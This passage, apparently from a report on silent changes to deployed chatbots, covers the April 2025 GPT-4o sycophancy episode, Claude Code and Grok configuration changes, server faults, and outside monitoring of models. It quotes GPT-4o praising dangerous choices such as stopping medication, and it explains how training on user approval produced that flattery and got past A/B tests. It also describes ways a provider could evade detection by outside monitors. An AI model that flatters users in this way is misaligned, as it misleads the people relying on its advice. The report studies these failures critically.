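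Many of the differences may have been minor. Logprob tracking detected no change between June and December 2025 in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a name that returned 129 different codes the following spring. This evidence is only suggestive because the periods don't overlap. The codes also gave some information about which model was running. The undated name gpt-4o shared 88 percent of its codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. A claim about a dated snapshot is therefore better supported than a claim about an alias, but outsiders still have to trust OpenAI that the weights are the same.

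Attestation could reduce the need to trust the provider. The provider would run the model in a protected area of a chip, and the chip would sign every answer with a key tied to the exact weights and software. Anyone could check that two answers came from the same configuration. The method requires the provider to cooperate and to use equipment that AI companies have not yet deployed at scale.

### Providers that try to hide a change

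The live trials of monitoring did not test it against providers trying to avoid detection. Will Cai and colleagues examined that case in 2025 and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis's summary, found that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. For example, a provider could send a tenth of all requests to a cheaper model. This could shift the distribution of answers by at most 0.1 on B3IT's scale, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones, which is below the cutoff of 0.5 used in the live trial.

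A provider could also learn to recognize the test. A request that consists of the letter "x" and asks for one token is easy to spot, and the provider could send it to the old model or refuse it. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although not on its own API. There is no evidence that it did this to prevent monitoring, but the change blocked the cheapest form of it.

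Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that testers publish some of their prompts and keep others secret, replacing the secret ones regularly. If a provider had adapted to the published prompts, only the secret ones would reveal the change. For open-weight models, another defense is the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. The tester draws one reply from the endpoint and about 100 from a copy of the published model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the endpoint's reply among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. No outsider can run this test on ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of the models behind it.

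### Why an alarm is not a grade

Users can't tell from an alarm whether the service became more or less accurate. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of the distance between two endpoints accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between the endpoints' scores on a set of programming problems. In one pair, both endpoints failed nearly every problem, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, so the distance was large although their accuracy was almost equal. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show which endpoint was more accurate, because the distance is the same either way.

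Alarms from the most sensitive methods are harder to interpret. A monitor that can detect one step of extra training will sometimes raise an alarm over a change that affects no one's answers. It is therefore sensible to follow an alarm with a graded test, as Chauvin and colleagues propose for logprob tracking. Detecting a five-point shift in one subject takes 345 questions, which is more practical once or twice a year than every week. Between alarms, a developer has a reason to keep giving the old record close to full weight.

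This work is much less useful to people who use a chat app. Apps don't report logprobs or let users set the temperature, so neither logprob tracking nor B3IT works there. Users can compare samples of text, but a test with 25 prompts and ten replies to each would take 250 separate conversations on every date, all with memory turned off. Users also can't rely on someone else's monitoring of the API, because the app's system prompt and router can change while every endpoint stays the same.

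## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users could see the change without a statistical test, and they soon posted screenshots of the model praising absurd or dangerous plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and on May 2 it published a long account of how it had trained, tested and approved the new version. Few updates that changed a chatbot's behavior without changing its name are as well documented.

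### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its release notes for that Friday listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. By Saturday Altman had conceded that the model still "glazes too much", slang for flattering people (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

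OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version back overnight and paying users during Tuesday. That day the company published a first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

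The Sunday patch led some outsiders to blame the system prompt for a fault that was in the model's weights. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025) then compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one called for directness and no "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the vibe instruction wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a system prompt has less effect on a model's output than a change in post-training.

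### What users were shown

One user made up a version of the trolley problem and claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT replied that this was a clear choice and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing." Another user wrote about stopping their medication and going through a spiritual awakening. According to CNN (2025), the chatbot answered, "I am so proud of you." A third asked about selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" in a reply quoted by Willison (2025), and the user said it had recommended investing $30,000.

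People share the most striking answers they get, so screenshots can't show how common such answers were. Earlier messages or a user's custom instructions may also have influenced some of them. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. But the company confirmed that the updated model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, though it did not say how often.

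Outsiders can no longer check how the April version behaved. The only remaining evidence is screenshots, OpenAI's account and what its employees told reporters. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to turn that month's version of GPT-4o into a dated model for developers, but it had not done so when *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) appeared. The last fixed snapshot dates from November 2024.

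### How approval became a reward

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy.

One change added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

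OpenAI has not published the signals or their weights, but a hypothetical example can show how harmless changes might combine badly. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward for each answer is the weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on users' ratings (invented example) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
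| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings make up more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to that weight would therefore reverse the ranking only when combined, and an engineer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Training repeats the comparison many times and favors the higher-scoring answer each time, so even a small lead can greatly change the model's behavior.

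The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It also reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts rely on the company's own analysis, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

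### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old one, also looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in this test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

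The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured whether users approved of the model, and training had just made the model better at winning approval. If people like flattery, they would have preferred HH whether its advice had improved or worsened, so their preference, like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower, was little evidence of the advice's quality.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

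Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the second suggests a clearer warning than OpenAI acknowledged. The company launched the update based on the user test and later described that as "the wrong call".

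### When praise loses its meaning

By April 25, OpenAI's release notes had recorded six updates to GPT-4o in under nine months, not all of which the company counts as major. Some entries gave very little detail about what had changed. The August 2024 entry opens with a joke about "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI said there that users tended to prefer the new version, and that it would like to say exactly how the responses differed but was still researching how to measure and communicate such changes.

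Altman posted about the April update and OpenAI listed it in its notes, so it was not completely silent. But OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the change, because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and that its notes contained too little information. In them, OpenAI described GPT-4o as better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes, which gave readers no reason to discount the model's praise.

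Praise is informative only if good ideas get more of it than bad ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot praised 80 percent of good business plans and 20 percent of bad ones. If half of all plans were good, a praised plan would have an 80 percent chance of being good. If an update then made the chatbot praise 95 percent of good plans and 85 percent of bad ones, that chance would fall to about 53 percent. A user who had learned from experience to trust the chatbot's praise would still assume the chance was 80 percent.

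How much the update damaged a track record would have depended on what the user asked. A record of sound answers about tax rates may have remained a good guide, though OpenAI published no comparison of how accurately the two versions answered factual questions. The record would have been a less reliable guide for someone who proposed a doubtful deduction and asked whether it was allowed, because a model that is readier to agree might approve it. A year-long record would not have helped anyone notice the change, because five days are little more than 1 percent of a year, too little to lower the average much.

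The update also shows that popularity can be a poor sign of reliability. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, and their preferences then helped it pass testing. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky found the same preference for flattery in experiments with 2,405 participants. A single flattering exchange also made participants less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

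GPT-4o's popularity probably overstated its quality even before the April update. The March 2025 version, which OpenAI restored at the end of April, had reached second place on LM Arena through people's votes. Yet Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the personality too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included the March version. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. A record from early April was therefore a much better guide after the rollback than during the five days of the April update, but the configuration was not exactly the same because OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt.

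A rollback changes only later answers. Anyone who had stopped taking a medicine or put money into a business because ChatGPT encouraged it had to learn about the fault separately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists as an open question how OpenAI had informed users that they had received such responses. It also notes that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

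### What OpenAI promised

On May 2, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not". It also promised to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates, as it did for major launches, so that users could understand "the good and the bad". Later in the same post, however, the company says only that it will try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. It remained unclear which version of the promise OpenAI meant to follow, since the o4-mini snapshot it withdrew in early June had no release note of its own.

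The promise about known limitations would have had a limited effect in April, because a company can't list a fault it has no test for. But Altman's remark about glazing shows that OpenAI could have mentioned flattery within a day or so of the launch.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over a behavior problem even when the A/B results looked good. In some cases it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase so that interested users could try a version before release. In its first statement, it had also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback from users. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than a rating given seconds after a compliment, but it still measures approval, and users can stay satisfied with wrong advice for a long time.

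### Whether the flattery returned

OpenAI first published measurements of sycophancy with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. On fixed sets of messages, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In a random sample of responses from early live tests, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69 percent less often with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with that summer's GPT-4o, so the results don't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

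The company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If it tested the model with a similar score, the improvement may look larger than it was, because the model had been trained to do well on that measure. The A/B test was a weak check on a model trained for approval for the same reason.

In outside tests, GPT-4o's successors have nevertheless done better in the most serious conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found this with GPT-5, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two later studies with similar results. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

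Everyday flattery has been harder to remove. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy. The models failed between 26.2 and 64.4 percent of them, and five of the eight failed about half or more. A system prompt that told the models to prioritize accuracy lowered every model's failure rate. But in 110 other scenarios, where the user deserved some validation, the same prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 0.9 to 25.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. These rates varied by 4 to 11 points between repeat runs, so most of the increase is real. A prompt like OpenAI's Sunday-night patch may therefore reduce a model's praise for good plans as well as bad ones.

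Newer models are not necessarily less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models from several developers by release date and found that all were sycophantic, with a slight upward trend since 2024 that could be chance. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in the second generation to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in the third.

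Milder flattery is also difficult to spot within a conversation. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in September 2026 that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it replied, "I agree with part of that". In a fresh conversation, she said that social media had made people lonelier, and it replied, "Broadly, yes." She tried each opinion only once, so the difference may be random. But an ordinary user would have seen only one of the two answers, and both included sensible qualifications.

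OpenAI was still making corrections 18 months after the rollback. On October 29, 2026, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give more concise answers and cut back on excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. This time OpenAI mentioned the flattery in its release notes. The update applied to people on the free and Go plans and those who use ChatGPT without logging in, but it did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. A free user and a Plus subscriber may now get different amounts of praise for the same business plan.

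## Changes to instructions, settings and servers that alter a chatbot without retraining

The flattery of April 2025 came from new training, but a company can also make a chatbot better or worse by changing the instructions, settings or servers around its model. An outsider who notices a difference can rarely tell which of these caused it. Companies have records of what their engineers changed and when, so the best evidence comes from the reports they publish after something goes wrong.

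### Three changes to Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a Claude model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that the results had worsened, and on April 23 it explained the causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three separate changes had affected Claude Code and two related products. The same models, reached directly through the API, had not changed.

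On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to freeze. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program and, after complaints, made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

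On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper for users to return to old sessions. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in the history it sends back at each turn, so the model can see why it made earlier edits. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug caused Claude Code to delete it again at every later turn and keep only the most recent block. The model kept working but seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

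On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The new model tended to write a lot, so the instruction capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

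Anthropic doesn't name that test or report how much its scores vary between identical runs, although chance is a less likely explanation because two models had a similar drop. No user could have measured a drop this small in the four days the limit was in place. If scores fell from 90 to 87 percent, detecting the change would take nearly 1,800 questions per version by the usual sample-size formula.

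Fortune (2026) later described the changes to Claude Code as quiet, which isn't quite accurate for the effort change, because Anthropic announced it to users. The repeated deletion of reasoning was a fault. The length limit comes closest to a silent update, since Anthropic does not mention telling anyone about it at the time.

### Why the decline looked vague

The three problems overlapped only in part. The table shows what someone who used Opus 4.6 with the default settings would have faced.

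| Dates in 2026 | Problems in Claude Code |
| --- | --- |
| March 4 to March 26 | Lower effort |
| March 26 to April 7 | Lower effort, and lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| April 7 to April 10 | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| April 10 to April 16 | None of the three |
| April 16 to April 20 | Length limit |

At least one problem was present on 41 of the 47 days, but the problems did not affect everyone. A programmer who had manually set the effort to high avoided the first problem, and one who finished every session in one sitting avoided the second. Two colleagues with the same model and subscription could therefore disagree about whether Claude Code had become worse and both be right. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

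The length limit was in place from Opus 4.7's first day in Claude Code, so people who tried the model there had no earlier record to compare it with. Their first impressions came entirely from a configuration that Anthropic abandoned four days later.

Each change got through Anthropic's checks for a different reason. Its tests had detected the drawback of lower effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Its tests of the length limit were too narrow. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Staff who used Claude Code didn't catch it either. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week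 to find and confirm the cause once they started looking.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same build of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every model each time it changes the system prompt, and to gradually introduce changes that might make the model less capable.

Outsiders monitoring Anthropic's API would have missed all three changes. Published test scores for Opus 4.6 had also become a worse guide to how the model performed in Claude Code, where many programmers were using it.

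### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A changed system prompt can do much more damage than the length limit did. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a version that replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When someone asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it explained the supposed genocide and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

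xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, which someone had made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat, which reproduced the company's statement, found it "far from precise" about the culprit and the technical details. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, so outsiders lost much of the evidence. xAI did not explain what had happened until late the next day.

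xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process. It promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Kachwala (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* that the company also decided to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

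In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

xAI looked for the cause much as Anthropic later did, by removing instructions and testing the effect. Willison (2025) quotes its findings. One of the instructions it blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with hateful posts instead of refusing. None of the three lines asks for hateful content. A reviewer could have read all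 of them in advance and seen only an attempt to make the bot livelier.

The company insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", NDTV reported. Musk, however, wrote on July 12 that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. The two accounts are compatible, since the old instructions may have set off the behavior while the model's training made it more likely to respond to them in this way.

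Musk had also announced on July 4 that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Outsiders could not reliably separate the effects of two changes in four days.

By July, xAI was publishing its prompts, but Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the instruction about political correctness did not appear in any published version. He argued that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, because the manual process was clearly inadequate. Until a company does that, users can't treat an unchanged public prompt as proof that the bot's instructions are unchanged.

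### Three server faults behind an unchanged Claude

The hardware and software that run a model can also make its answers worse. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, and on September 17 Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) described three faults in the company's servers. The table gives the dates for Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Repaired | Share of requests |
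| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 to 16 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | By September 2 | Not given |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Not given |

Anthropic had set up servers for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer inputs. From August 5, a routing error sent a few ordinary requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent many more requests there, and the worst hour came on August 31.

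A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests is extremely hard to find by testing. If a tester had sent 200 questions to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, fewer than two on average would have gone to the wrong servers. But such a fault can still affect many people. At a steady 0.8 percent, someone who sent 44 unrelated requests would have about a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. Programming tools send many requests, and about 30 percent of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

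The effect was also uneven across users, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. In the extreme case, a fault that misdirected 16 percent of requests would give 16 users in 100 only degraded answers and leave the other 84 unaffected. A friend's good report would then have been weak evidence about one's own answers, even for the same model on the same day. Customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud service were affected much less. The share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

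A misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never have appeared, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Some users could notice this corruption themselves, since recognizing a stray Thai word doesn't require knowing whether a tax answer is correct. The other two faults didn't produce such visible signs.

The third fault affected how the software chose each token. Before picking one at random, Claude's software discards the least likely candidates. Many chips share the work of calculating the probabilities, so the software has to compare their results. Some of its operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes discarded that token. Anthropic discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

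In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Since batch size varies with other people's traffic, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug also came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

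Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed. It warned that the exact method might include slightly different tokens in borderline cases, and that a few developers might want to adjust their sampling settings. The repaired service therefore differed slightly from the one that had earned Claude's reputation before August.

Anthropic's ordinary tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day. It added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its public status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12, more than two weeks after the bug appeared.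 The full explanation came out 43 days after the first fault began.

### Which ChatGPT model answers a message

The quality of a chatbot's answers can also change when a company changes which of its existing models replies. GPT-5 came with a router that sent some ChatGPT messages to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons before it answers. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed this automatic switching to reasoning for users on the free and Go plans, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. GPT-5.2 Instant, the cheapest model in its series, then answered them by default. OpenAI recorded the change in its release notes, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, called it a quiet removal that affected hundreds of millions of users.

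An invented example shows how much such a change could matter. Suppose one question in five is hard. The fast model gets 95 percent of the easy questions right and 60 percent of the hard ones, while the reasoning model gets 90 percent of the hard ones right. If the router sends every hard question to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast model, ChatGPT is right 94 percent of the time. Without the router, the fast model answers everything and ChatGPT is right 88 percent of the time. Its error rate doubles although neither model has changed, and on hard questions it rises from 10 to 40 percent.

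Even people who choose a model may not get it for every message. In late September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o found that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message.

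OpenAI had described the plan earlier that month as a safeguard for moments of acute distress. The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covered far more than that. It also reported that users had identified one of the substitute models as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name not shown in the menu.

Some experts and users welcomed the safeguards. Others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, and the company gave itself 120 days to improve the system. One subscriber complained in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that he was paying for GPT-4o but could not keep a conversation on it. He suspected a bug because his chat seemed to stay on the other model regardless of the topic. This is only one user's report,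 but it shows how little information he had to tell a safety feature from a fault.

OpenAI had a good reason for the switch. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, so many of the substituted answers were probably safer. But the switch was a problem for users because it happened on the subjects where they were likely to rely most on their sense of a familiar model. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o about work and recipes for a year might then have received an answer about a bereavement from a model they had never chosen.

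Turley repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only people who suspect a switch. The router also handled each message separately, so it might have sent a question about the active model to a different model from the one that wrote the answer in doubt. It is unclear from Turley's statement whether ChatGPT would then have named the model that wrote that answer.

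### Fallback between Claude models

Anthropic uses a similar method in some of its 2026 models but normally tells users about each switch. Its most important use is in Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model released in June 2026. Safety classifiers check every request for dangerous uses, such as breaking into computers or designing toxins. If they flag a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and a label on the response shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with the older model until the user switches back.

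App users can turn the fallback off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Developers using the API get a substitute answer only if they set up a fallback. The same request to Fable 5 may therefore get a refusal on the API and an answer from another model in the app.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a web page the user never saw can trigger a switch to another model even when the question is harmless. Two people who ask the same thing may then get answers from different models, but they can tell from the labels.

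Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness at helping people build advanced language models, and at first users got no notice when the limit affected their requests. The company disclosed the limit in the model's 319-page system card, in a passage that appears in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the measure as a silent switch to a less capable model. Affected users would have seen a weaker answer under the Fable 5 name, with no way of knowing that Anthropic had intended it.

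Anthropic reversed the policy within days of the release, after an outcry from researchers. It explained the original choice in a post from its ClaudeDevs account on X, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so a visible safeguard has to be broader than an invisible one and stops more harmless requests. Using a narrower, invisible safeguard let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic called that "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users would see more mistaken flags while it refined the system.

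The argument for secrecy has some merit, because the hidden version of the safeguard probably did interfere with fewer legitimate users. But it also meant that users couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused a disappointing answer in this field. One person who replied to the post pointed out that nobody could compare test results while the safeguard was hidden, whereas testers could now sort answers by the model that wrote them.

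The episode is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April statement about the problems with Claude Code, which said that the company never intentionally degrades its models. Seven weeks later it had deliberately made a model less helpful for certain requests without telling the people who sent them. Anthropic might reply that it had restricted a use and had not changed the model, but a user who received the weaker answer could not have seen the difference.

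Even with visible labels, the model that answers a given kind of question can change quickly. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. They fell back to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by early August. Anthropic then retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Someone who selected Fable 5 throughout the summer and asked about blood test results could have had answers from three models in about two months. The change also reached Anthropic's own apps before it reached some of the cloud services that sell access to Claude.

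Fallback to an older model can occasionally keep that model's track record relevant. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model, while the newer Opus 5.5 passes some questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. A toxicologist who moves to Opus 5.5 may therefore still get answers from Opus 5 to the questions that matter most at work. A year of experience with Opus 5 would then be better evidence about those answers than Opus 5.5's test scores.

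### Which incidents companies explain

No outsider could have discovered that a program deleted Claude's reasoning only after an hour of inactivity, or that a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding another bug. But companies decide which incidents to explain in such detail. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not usually share so much technical detail, but was making an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Both of its reports, and both of xAI's, followed public complaints. A fault that made tax answers slightly less accurate might never cause enough complaints to prompt an investigation, especially if users can't tell when an answer is wrong.

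Short explanations of faults leave users with little to act on. In August 2026, Grok sent nonsensical replies to some users, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. According to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and fixed it. Users can't tell from that explanation whether the bug had also been producing readable but wrong answers, which would be a reason to recheck earlier advice.

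Denials are even harder to check. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. The faults it described are a plausible alternative explanation for what users had noticed. Outside monitoring could in principle test the claim for the API, but users of the chat app can only rely on the company's statement.

Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. Willison welcomed the detail in Anthropic's 2025 report but wrote in the same post that the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had "taken a notable hit". Someone who ranked companies by their number of published faults would put Anthropic, which released two detailed reports in about seven months, below a competitor that had more faults and explained none of them.

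## How well user complaints detect a real change

Complaints led Anthropic to three real problems in Claude Code. But people also complain about chatbots that haven't changed, and those cases are less well documented because companies don't usually publish long reports when they find no fault. The well-known cases therefore make complaints seem more reliable than they are.

### How many complaints an unchanged chatbot would produce

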